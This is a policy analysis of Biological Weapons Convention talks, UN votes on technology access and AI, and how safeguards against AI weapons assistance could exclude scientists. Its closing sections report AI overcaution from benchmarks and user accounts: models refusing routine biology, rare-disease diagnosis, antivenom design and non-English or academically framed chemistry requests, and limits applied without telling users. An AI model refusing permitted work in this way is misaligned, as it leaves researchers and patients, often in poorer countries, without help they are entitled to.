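Developing countries disagreed over the reference to Article X. The demand for it came mainly from China, Cuba, Iran and Belarus. Uganda's delegate warned that naming only Article X could leave out Article VII, which concerns help for a country endangered by a breach of the treaty. That could leave unclear whether the guidance on transfers would apply if Uganda were responding to a suspicious outbreak. Côte d'Ivoire wanted to return to the facilitators' original text, which it thought had brought all sides together. Tunisia said that transfers also involve Article III and that it made more sense to drop the reference to Article X. Many developing countries may share those four countries' frustration over refused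 sales without wanting to spend the last days of a negotiation on this remedy.

### The compromise that almost held

India returned the next morning with a compromise from the small group, under which national rules would be consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article X". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that meeting, India said everyone in the small group could accept this wording. The full meeting approved the opening of the transfer paragraph and the clause on peaceful purposes, but then stalled on the compromise.

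The United States strongly preferred to name no article, saying that mentioning Article X without Articles III or VII would unbalance the text. France, Germany, Japan and Mali agreed, as did Meyer, who argued that singling out one article makes the others seem less important. Cuba, China, Iran and Belarus replied that it was natural to name Article X, the article on cooperation, in a section on cooperation. South Korea could consider the mention of Article X but opposed any reference to export control regimes, including the one still in brackets.

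The American delegate then offered a trade. The United States could accept the reference to Article X if a further paragraph encouraged members to give assistance under that article in support of the whole treaty, including Article III. This was a clever proposal. Help with Article III would include help in setting up export controls, so part of the cooperation that developing countries wanted would go towards the kind of rules that some of them were complaining about. (A country with reliable controls of its own may, however, find suppliers more willing to sell to it.)

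China answered that Article X has no direct relation to Article III. Cuba said the proposal would start a much larger argument, and Iran also rejected it. Iran then proposed adding the review conferences' old wording that Article III should not be used to restrict peaceful transfers. South Africa suggested approving the part of the sentence that everyone accepted and leaving the rest for later, but Iran rejected that too.

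States had not settled the sentence about national rules when the session ended. The facilitators were still discussing whether to move the original American paragraph on transfer controls to the section on national laws, where it might attract less opposition.

Article XI of the chemical treaty is binding and goes further than anything China or Iran requested in August, yet the Australia Group's members have kept their licensing systems under it. Winning a non-binding sentence in a BWC report seems unlikely to do more to change an exporter's decision. Inspections would probably help buyers more, but the BWC group has proposed only further talks on verification.

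### What delegates say in private

Diplomats seem to disagree less about export controls in private than in formal meetings. Between June 2024 and January 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries to discuss Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They held 35 interviews with 48 experts from 26 countries, 29 of whom worked on or with BWC delegations. The researchers promised not to attribute any remarks, then sorted the interviews by theme to compare what different groups raised.

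Participants from both rich and poor countries broadly supported export controls. Several, including some from the NAM, said that controls can make cooperation easier by reassuring everyone that the recipient handles dangerous materials properly. Delegates also tended to describe Articles III and X as complementary. The most specific complaint was that a buyer who never learns why an export was refused can neither contest the refusal nor fix the problem. A procedure for explaining refusals would address this complaint and leave the final decision with the exporter, but the August text stopped short of creating one.

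Participants disagreed much more about what Article X is for. Several delegations, particularly from the NAM and poorer countries, saw development as part of a bargain in which they had given up biological weapons in return for access to biology. Others, more often from Western countries, saw the BWC as a security treaty and thought assistance should concentrate on deliberate biological threats. This disagreement affects what countries offer. The treaty's assistance database held 76 requests but only 30 offers. Requests tended to be for equipment, technology and general capacity, and offers for help with non-proliferation and national laws. No participant could name a partnership that had come from the database.

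The interviewees' agreement on export controls may not reflect the views of the treaty's members as a whole. Thirteen delegations declined to take part, and the researchers caution that their sample is not representative. People who agree to an interview about Article X may also be more conciliatory than the officials who write their instructions. The interviews are still useful because participants were promised anonymity, and a delegate from a NAM country has little to gain by praising export controls in public.

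The study also found that few participants had direct experience of sanctions. Representatives of donor countries said sanctions block very few medical transfers, and one independent expert described serious barriers to buying research equipment.

### How far the draft deals with AI

In the BWC Working Group, AI appears more in the speeches than in the draft text. When Meyer opened the August session, he cited recent reports of viruses designed with AI. He spoke of new security problems and opportunities for medicine, and warned that governments might fall behind in understanding and governing AI. The science recommendations in the group's October 2025 draft refer to "emerging and converging technologies", which would certainly include AI, but they do not name it.

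One of those recommendations concerns national measures to prevent the misuse of biology arising from such technologies. Under it, members should take national circumstances and relevant international agreements into account, but can otherwise choose the measures themselves. A government could cite it in support of a law restricting biological AI models, which are trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins. If the law kept foreign scientists from using a model, other governments might invoke the contested sentence on national transfer rules against it, but they would first have to show that using a model counts as a transfer. Nothing in the August debate suggests the delegates had this case in mind, but the wording they choose for fermenters and virus samples could also apply to software.

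The science mechanism is a more likely place for a direct discussion of AI. Under text agreed in August, its Review Group would report to members every year and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. The experts would act as individuals, not as government representatives.

Members have not settled who those experts would be. Niger asked for the selection to reflect "equitable geographical representation", and the United States was the only country not to join a consensus on this. Uganda's delegate said it would be shocking for experts to discuss outbreaks without anyone from a country that has so many. Panama added that Latin America, Africa and Europe are vulnerable in different ways. The same reasoning applies to AI, because experts who advise on which capabilities are dangerous will also influence which ones governments feel safe sharing. A panel drawn mostly from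 countries that already have the technology could easily underestimate how much other countries lose by going without it.

### The December session

The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, so that the report could go to the 2027 review conference, and asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money. The outcome was still pending.

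Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought members would be back where they were in 2021, because they would not repeat four years of work. Meyer was already worried about delay even if the talks succeeded. He wanted the 2027 conference to be able to put some decisions into effect at once, since the next one is not due until 2032.

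Guthrie reported that a few delegates, speaking for themselves, had begun to wonder whether another forum would be better. He considered the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could take on investigating alleged attacks and arranging the scientific advice needed to do so. Because the Protocol has no counterpart to Article X, governments that moved the work there could avoid the argument over cooperation, and developing countries would lose the bargaining power that the paired mechanisms give them.

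## Which governments apply the complaint to AI, and how much support do they have?

BWC negotiators have hardly discussed AI, so the best evidence of governments' views comes from the UN General Assembly. There China has linked the old complaint about export controls to AI, and Russia and Cuba have argued that a few countries and companies should not control the technology. According to press accounts of their statements around the Assembly's votes in November and December 2026, none of the three objected to a rule against AI help with weapons. Any claim that they oppose such a rule is an inference from their older positions on chemicals and laboratory equipment. The inference is reasonable, but a government that wants better chips or cheaper models may not object to a chatbot refusing to explain nerve agents.

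### What China's resolution asks for

The Assembly's resolution on peaceful uses, which refers to an "inalienable right" to exchange technology, is a Chinese initiative. China first proposed it in 2021, and the Assembly adopted new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

In the short operative part of the 2024 version, according to the UN General Assembly record, the Assembly urges all states, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", to promote cooperation on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. In particular, they should not keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". That phrase comes from Article XI of the CWC and leaves exporters as much discretion in the resolution as in the treaty. The Assembly also encourages states to continue discussions, possibly towards "guiding principles", and puts the subject back on its agenda two years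 later.

The preamble is more contentious. In 2022 the Assembly said only that undue restrictions "persist". In 2024 it called them "undue and increasing", singled out unilateral coercive measures "that violate international law", and objected to attempts to impose such measures through non-proliferation arrangements.

China made concessions on other points. In 2022, the UN General Assembly had said that exporter groups should be open to all states and should not restrict technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. In the 2024 version, the groups need only be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and only "undue" restrictions are wrong. Australia Group members could accept much of that, since they deny that any of their restrictions are undue.

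In a working paper issued before the 2024 vote, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs derives the right to peaceful use from the right to development and denies that it is a by-product of non-proliferation obligations. This argument matters more for AI than any of the edits above. Under the weapons treaties, none of which covers AI, the right extends only as far as each treaty's subject, whereas a right that comes from development would extend to any useful technology, including AI. The ministry's list of technologies includes nuclear technology, biology, chemistry, electronics, communications and aerospace. Neither the list nor the 2024 resolution includes AI.

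Support in the Assembly grew over the first three votes:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |

China gained 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, while abstentions fell by 8, the number of countries that did not vote fell by 19, and the number of opponents stayed the same. China therefore seems to have won over countries that had abstained or not voted, but hardly any of the countries whose export controls it wants to change. Its 105 votes were a majority of the UN's 193 members, though well short of two-thirds.

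### The "technological iron curtain"

The Assembly adopted the fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, welcomed the result the same day and said the resolution had again passed with a high vote, but he gave no count (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua, 2026).

He then said that emerging technologies such as AI were developing quickly and that the gap between North and South in technology and development kept widening. He said the resolution expressed developing countries' legitimate demands and set out specific requirements for removing undue restrictions. He added that abusing export controls and building a "technological iron curtain" had no popular support.

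This is the clearest official link between the peaceful-use complaint and AI, but it is weak. A month earlier, when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft, a spokeswoman defended developing countries' right to peaceful technology. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a short report of that briefing, does not mention AI. A sentence at a press conference may signal a new policy, or the spokesman may just have chosen a topical example.

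Guo was also objecting to export controls, which differ from a ban on weapons assistance. Export controls on AI determine who may have the technology, whatever they want it for, while a ban on weapons assistance determines what an AI system may do for anyone, so it should apply equally to users in Texas and Tianjin. A Chinese hospital that cannot buy advanced chips because of export controls can complain of discrimination, but it would have a much weaker complaint about a model that refuses to help any user make a toxin. The complaint would become stronger if companies enforced the ban by excluding whole countries or by trusting only users from institutions they already knew.

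### Why the opponents vote no

New Zealand has repeatedly opposed the resolution. In 2024 its delegate told the First Committee that New Zealand strongly supports cooperation on development but that the text, even after that year's changes, "would undermine export control regimes" (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *United Nations General Assembly*). SIPRI reports that many other governments have also taken the resolutions as a criticism of the four main export-control groups and a threat to their long-term viability, at a time when the groups already have other problems. The four are the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods such as electronics.

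A recommendation does not require any exporter to change a licence, so the likelier danger to the groups is loss of legitimacy. If all UN members wrote guiding principles on peaceful uses, a refused buyer could judge the exporters' lists by a standard that the exporters had not chosen. Officials in a country considering the lists might also hesitate to adopt them.

China's ministry replies that it does not want to abolish export controls. In its working paper, it accepts that necessary controls reduce security risks and that every state has a sovereign right to them. It cites the groups' own guidelines against its critics. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, have promised not to impede genuine civilian trade. The ministry argues that discussion at the UN could make the groups more legitimate. It also accuses "a certain country" of wanting to rebuild CoCom, the committee through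 which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

China has the stronger argument on the wording, because nothing in the 2024 text requires a government to approve a sale it considers dangerous. But the opponents are right about the text's direction. In it, the Assembly also declares that proliferation concerns are "best addressed" through universal and non-discriminatory agreements, and so treats the exporters' groups as second best at most.

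### How developing countries voted

The totals hide a good deal of disagreement among developing countries. In 2024 the First Committee voted separately on two paragraphs before it voted on the whole text. One was the complaint about undue restrictions and coercive measures, and the other encouraged further talks and possible guiding principles. Requests for votes on the draft came from the United States, the United Kingdom and India, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record by a disarmament monitoring group. The roll calls in the UN General Assembly's record show how far some countries were prepared to go:

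| Country | Complaint about restrictions | Talks and guiding principles | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | For | For | For |
| Pakistan | For | For | For |
| Nigeria | For | For | For |
| South Africa | For | For | For |
| Iran | Abstained | For | For |
| Brazil | Abstained | For | For |
| Singapore | Abstained | For | For |
| Mexico | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Against | Abstained |
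| Argentina | Against | Against | Against |

Membership of the exporters' groups explains the voting pattern better than wealth does. Forty of the Australia Group's 42 member countries, including Argentina, voted against the text as a whole, casting most of the 53 votes against it. India and Mexico, the group's newest members, abstained. The other five of the seven countries behind the 2000 BWC paper on refused transfers all voted in favour.

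India's votes are the most striking because exporters had refused it for decades, yet it opposed both the paragraph complaining about refusals and talks on guiding principles. The roll call does not record reasons. One plausible explanation is that India now has a say in what the Australia Group controls and would lose influence if the discussion moved to the General Assembly. It may also have been reluctant to support a Chinese initiative.

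Brazil was willing to discuss principles but not to endorse the accusation. Iran's abstention on the same paragraph is harder to understand, because Iran is among the harshest critics of sanctions. Perhaps it disliked the reference to coercive measures "that violate international law", which could imply that some are lawful.

A government can vote in favour and still support export controls. When Singapore backed the first version in 2021, its delegate called the text compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements and urged governments to build a robust global export control regime, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). Three years later Singapore voted for the whole text again but would not support the paragraph on undue restrictions. Singapore should therefore not be counted among the governments that regard the Australia Group as technology denial.

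African countries gave China its strongest support. In committee, 48 of the continent's 54 states voted for the whole text, nearly half of the 102 votes in favour, and none voted against. Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar abstained, though Madagascar later said it had meant to vote yes. Latin American and Caribbean countries were much more doubtful, accounting for 15 of the 25 abstentions.

The large African vote shows that the general principle is popular. It is weaker evidence of how governments view any particular restriction, because they can vote for the principle without giving anything up. When BWC delegates had to settle on wording in August, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia did not side with China and Iran, even though Uganda had co-sponsored China's resolution two years before.

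### What the blocs have said

China's ministry says it took some of the new language on restrictions from two summit declarations, one by the Non-Aligned Movement in January 2024 and the other by the Group of 77 and China in September 2023. (The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that bargains mostly on economic questions.) Both declarations called for an end to undue restrictions on peaceful uses. They give China's argument support from beyond China, although members of such blocs (India, for example, belongs to both) often accept joint declarations that they would not defend alone.

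The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has focused on the military dangers of AI. Speaking for the movement in the First Committee in October 2025, Uganda expressed grave concern about any use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons (*Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda*, 2025). It also wanted the UN's disarmament bodies to deal with military AI, with every country taking part on an equal footing. It asserted a right to import equipment and technology in connection with nuclear energy, not AI.

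The same statement contains the sentence about universal and non-discriminatory agreements that appears in China's resolution. Uganda applied it to nuclear proliferation, but NAM members could easily apply it to AI. They would then have grounds to object to a weapons-assistance prohibition that only a few rich countries had negotiated, and less reason to object if all countries had negotiated the same prohibition.

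The Assembly's 2024 decisions on weapons support this reading. It adopted, without a vote, texts on the BWC and on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Most developing countries evidently do not see every international discussion of AI and security as an attack on their development.

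Concern about access to AI is also far more widespread than the disputes over China's resolution suggest. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations mentioned AI in their speeches at the Assembly's annual general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. Closing the debate, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI governance must attend to the needs of developing countries and prevent a new divide. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on the gap in access to AI in 2024, a few months after an American one on safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and China could both accept a general promise of wider access, at least while it obliged nobody to share anything in particular.

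### The November 2026 vote on AI governance

A Russian draft in November 2026 did not have that consensus. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result and the speeches from the UN's press release. Russian state media reported 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

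The draft covers non-military AI and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss using AI for development. It also covers support for two bodies the Assembly set up in 2025, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Russian drafters stress that AI must not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies, and they call for wider access for developing countries, as Алешин reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026).

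Most of the opponents' stated objections were about procedure. Ireland objected on the European Union's behalf that the text was out of step with an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus, while the United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

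Russia denied that it was duplicating other processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, above all on technology sharing and development assistance, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Both sides may be partly right. Governments that dislike a demand for technology often find it easier to object to the forum than to the demand. But the procedural complaint was not just a Western excuse, since Mexico voted for the draft and still asked the committee to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

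Cuba came closest to the older argument about technology denial, saying that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue.

Mexico and Zambia voted differently on China's resolution in 2024, when Mexico abstained and Zambia voted in favour. Paraguay abstained in 2024 and opposed the Russian draft. So a country's vote on peaceful uses is a poor predictor of its vote on AI. The Russian text received 26 fewer votes in favour than China's had in the full Assembly, and almost twice as many abstentions. Many delegations say they want wider access to AI, so their hesitation was probably more about the process, or Russia's sponsorship, than about access.

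The 79 votes for the draft and 57 against it show very little about support for limits on weapons help. A delegate could vote for the draft and also want AI companies to block every question about nerve agents, or vote against it and think such blocks go too far, so neither supporters nor critics of a ban can claim either group of voters. The vote does suggest that a ban on weapons assistance would run into disputes over who negotiates and who pays, even among countries with no objection to its content.

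### Whether the motives matter

Sceptics say that some governments use the peaceful-use argument for other ends, chiefly to escape sanctions or weaken a rival's export controls. Some evidence supports this. China's co-sponsors in 2024 included Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, all under American or European sanctions at the time, and that year's text gave sanctions more prominence than the 2022 text had. Rivalry played a part from the start. When China introduced the resolution in 2021, its representative complained of the "abuse" of export controls, and an observer contrasted the initiative with the new agreement to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines, as Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post.

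Russia's position on AI is open to the same suspicion. Russia is under heavy technology sanctions, so it has an obvious interest in the principle that nobody should monopolise technology, whether or not developing countries benefit.

But the charge does not fit most of the supporters. Twenty of China's 34 co-sponsors were African, and few of them had a major quarrel with Western exporters over chips or submarines. Some may have wanted to please China, a large lender on the continent, and a roll call doesn't show whether a country voted for that reason or out of conviction. Still, many of these countries have real difficulty getting laboratory supplies, so they would have had reason to support the proposal whoever made it.

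A bad motive does not make a claim false. If a supplier wrongly refuses reagents to a vaccine laboratory, the refusal is just as wrong when a sanctioned government reports it. Exporters also have interests. American companies profit from a lead in AI, but few people would take that as proof that the US government invented its worries about biological weapons.

Motives matter when the only evidence for a claim is a government's word. China gave no data for its claim that refusals fall mostly on developing countries, and a government with a stake in the answer should have to supply some. Motives also affect what a concession can achieve. A guarantee of peaceful scientific access in a ban on AI weapons help might satisfy a country mainly worried that its researchers will lose good tools. It would do nothing about the sanctions on Russia or the export controls that Guo condemned, so negotiators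 should not expect it to win Russia's or China's support by itself.

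## How could a ban on weapons assistance keep legitimate scientists out?

A ban on AI help with weapons would forbid very little of what biologists and chemists do. They could still lose a lot of AI help with legitimate work, because AI companies have a motive to refuse anyone they cannot tell apart from a weapon-maker.

The loss would probably build up in steps:

1. A company that faces penalties needs an automatic filter to catch forbidden requests.
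2. It sets the filter wide, so that it blocks some harmless requests as well.
3. When scientists complain, it exempts those who can prove who they are. Everyone else stays behind the filter.
4. It may also decline to serve some countries, or leave risky data out of a model's training.
5. A government may decide that the filter isn't good enough and restrict the model itself.

Even without an international ban, companies and the US government have already taken versions of most of these steps.

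### How one company blocked almost all of biology

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026 with "almost all biology queries blocked". It explained why two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests suggested that the model could significantly help a would-be attacker. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and passed anything suspicious to an older, less capable model. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately had them also redirect questions that were very likely harmless. Building a more exact classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the company preferred to give the model to users outside biology first.

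Weapons risk explains why Anthropic wanted a filter, but the release schedule partly explains why the filter was so crude.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which in its own tests cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85%. Students, patients and doctors gained most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives much the same warning for later versions, up to Fable 5.2. A drug designer can still get help from the older model, so the loss is whatever extra help the newer one would have given.

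Anthropic did all this without a legal ban, and complaints from paying customers gave it a commercial reason to loosen the filter. Under a ban with heavy penalties, customers would still complain, but each loosening would carry a legal risk, so the correction might well take longer than two months.

Some of Fable's other limits have little to do with weapons of mass destruction. The model blocks attempts to extract its reasoning and certain work on building advanced AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first applied the limit on AI development without showing users that it was doing so, then apologised and made it visible. A ban on weapons assistance would require neither limit, so neither should count among the ban's harms to science.

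### What BioTIER measured

Over-refusal is an AI system's refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one. A company can eliminate over-refusal by answering everything, so a fair test has to include dangerous requests too. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built such a test, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues describe in *BioTIER* (2026). Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

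| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as how to evade the screening of DNA orders | 249 | Refuse general users |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Always answer |

The researchers gave every prompt to each of 52 models from ten developers ten times. A jury of three smaller models then judged whether each answer contained the substance of what was requested.

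Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which calls over-refusal a minority failure for most publicly available models. Refusal rates on the two riskier sets ranged from 5.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the fewest harmless prompts, at 76.3%.

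A newer result is consistent with this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that a new language model scored 97.2% on the harmless prompts, while the models compared with it scored 97.7% to 100%.

Stronger safeguards don't have to block more harmless prompts. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the riskier prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points.

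The strictest models' mistakes clustered in subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. The researchers find this fairly reassuring because it means the models are not refusing biology in general, but it is less reassuring for people who work on infectious diseases, whose jobs involve those subjects.

The scoring also doesn't measure what unverified scientists lose when a model refuses to help them. If a virologist without verified status asks one of the 149 dual-use questions, BioTIER counts a refusal as correct. That standard is reasonable for a public chatbot, but it means a model could score perfectly while refusing much of what an unverified specialist needs.

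### Tests closer to a working day

Other researchers have used longer tasks or real examination questions, and found many more refusals. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 before the August update. It refused a substantial share of questions on six of their eight tests:

| Test | Subject | Refused |
|---|---|---|
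| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Published biomedical research | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist medical exams | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist clinical images | 8.0% |
| PathVQA | Microscope images of tissue | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text test. On RareBench, Fable 5 refused nearly every case of severe inherited metabolic disease in children, including phenylketonuria, which doctors treat with a special diet. Diagnosing phenylketonuria poses no obvious weapons risk. With reworded prompts, the model still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before.

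Okonkwo and colleagues also looked for the promised switch to an older model and found no trace of it in 1,945 refusals. This is probably because they used Fable 5 through its programming interface, where, according to Anthropic, customers have to set up the switch themselves. A laboratory that writes its own software could easily miss this and get no answer. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but honest users have to pay it too.

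A refusal disrupts more work when an AI agent is carrying out many steps on its own. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

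One pair of tasks suggests why a filter might block routine work and miss hazardous work. The routine task asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The hazardous task asked for help producing an unnamed protein, which only the attached sequence file would identify as a toxin. A filter triggered by words such as "toxin" would block the first request and allow the second. With GPT-5.5, the company's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, while the model itself declined only 4%. Snakebite mostly harms poor rural people in the tropics, so wrongly blocking antivenom work would harm some parts of the world more than others.

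Wintermute and colleagues caution that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a company could reasonably refuse a few of them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that one of the researchers, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, described his work with leading AI models in May 2026 as a daily experience of "frustration".

These results are consistent with BioTIER's 98%. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and fairly conceptual, whereas a research task involves data files and technical vocabulary, and one refusal can end the job. As an illustration, if a filter wrongly blocks 2% of steps, the blocks are independent, and an agent needs ten steps to finish a job, about 18% of jobs will fail.

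Refusal rates seem to vary mostly by company, not by the company's home country. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stayed the same and only the target changed, from a human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model's provider strongly predicted refusals, but the provider's home jurisdiction did not, though the sample included only one European model.

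Under their rules, tuberculosis research counts as borderline because laboratories handle the bacterium under strict containment. Scientists in countries where tuberculosis is common will therefore ask more borderline questions, even if they are no more interested in weapons than anyone else.

There is less evidence on chemistry, but it raises a problem that tests in English would miss. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) reports a test of three safety filters on requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 harmless ones, rewritten in various ways. Meta's Llama Guard blocked 34.1% of the harmless requests and only 26.0% of the risky ones. In one format, it blocked every request translated into Welsh, Swahili, Khmer or Uzbek, whether the compound was risky or harmless.

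OpenAI's filter, GPT-OSS Safeguard, let most requests through but blocked all 108 with an academic framing, including 36 about harmless reference compounds. Attackers do pose as academics, so there is reason for suspicion, but a chemist who truthfully says a question is for a university course could be worse off for saying so. The test covered few compounds and used deliberately altered requests, so it shows that filters can fail in this way, but not how often they fail real Swahili speakers.

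### Who gets the exemption

The obvious remedy is for AI companies to exempt scientists they have vetted, an approach called trusted access. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. The company decides who qualifies. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and whether they have authority to sign for the organisation, so someone with a personal subscription cannot simply apply alone.

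The rollout of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences, shows how scientists' access can depend on the country where their institution is based. OpenAI first limited it to qualified American business customers, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. In June 2026 it opened an updated version to eligible organisations worldwide, Tarre reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to universities in the United States, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A university elsewhere has to apply as an organisation with a business agreement.

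Safety explains why OpenAI wants to know who its users are, and an organisation can be held responsible in ways that an individual subscriber can't. But safety doesn't explain why OpenAI would limit an academic plan to the United States. Commercial reasons or administrative convenience seem more likely.

Scientists complain about such restrictions in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One researcher, whose coding assistant had stopped in the middle of an overnight job, warned that the restrictions would add to the barriers for scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to computing and laboratory supplies is already unequal. The system also blocked a question from a virologist in Taiwan about how acidity changes inside cells infected with an enterovirus. The virologist's university had no institutional account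 for requesting trusted access and no budget to buy one.

These are anonymous anecdotes, and Taiwan is not poor. An American doctoral student in the same thread reported no longer being able to use the model for half of their work. In these posts, access depends on whether an institution has signed an agreement, which need not follow nationality. Scientists in poorer countries would still be shut out more often if fewer of their universities can afford one.

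An invented example shows how far this alone could go. Suppose that scientists in each of two countries send 10,000 legitimate requests, that the filter wrongly flags 5% of requests, and that verified scientists are exempt:

| Illustrative figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| From verified scientists | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| From unverified scientists | 2,000 | 8,000 |
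| Wrongly blocked, at 5% of unverified requests | 100 | 400 |

The rule mentions no country, yet scientists in Country B lose four times as many requests. The ratio depends only on the share of requests from unverified scientists. If the company cut its error rate by 85%, the losses would fall to 15 and 60, a large gain for both countries, but Country B would still lose four times as many requests. Raising the verified share in Country B from 20% to 60% would halve its original loss to 200 and halve the ratio too. In this example, that reduces the inequality more than a better filter would, but reduces the total harm less.

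The example may understate the problem, because it assumes that scientists in both countries ask equally sensitive questions. If Country B's scientists work more on tuberculosis or snake venom and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their requests, they lose 800 requests. The example also leaves out scientists who stop asking after a few refusals, much as the export statistics leave out sales that no supplier attempted.

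BioTIER, BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench document that over-refusal happens, but they compare models rather than users, so they cannot show whether a scientist in Kampala meets more refusals than one in Boston. The terms of access make it plausible that over-refusal falls hardest on developing countries, and a few personal accounts support this. Real figures would have to come from the companies, which could count wrongly blocked requests by country and by verified status.

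### Country lists and missing data

AI companies also choose which countries to serve, within the limits of sanctions law. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and a scientist anywhere else is not allowed to open an account, however harmless the research.

Anthropic's programme of free research credits offered selected researchers up to $20,000, but citizens of Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria, among others, could not apply, according to VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program*. Anthropic's official rules also put applications through a biosecurity assessment. Since that assessment already looks for dangerous projects, the nationality rule probably reflects sanctions or rivalry more than concern about the proposed research. An Iranian crop scientist is excluded whatever the reason, and better screening for biological risks would not change that.

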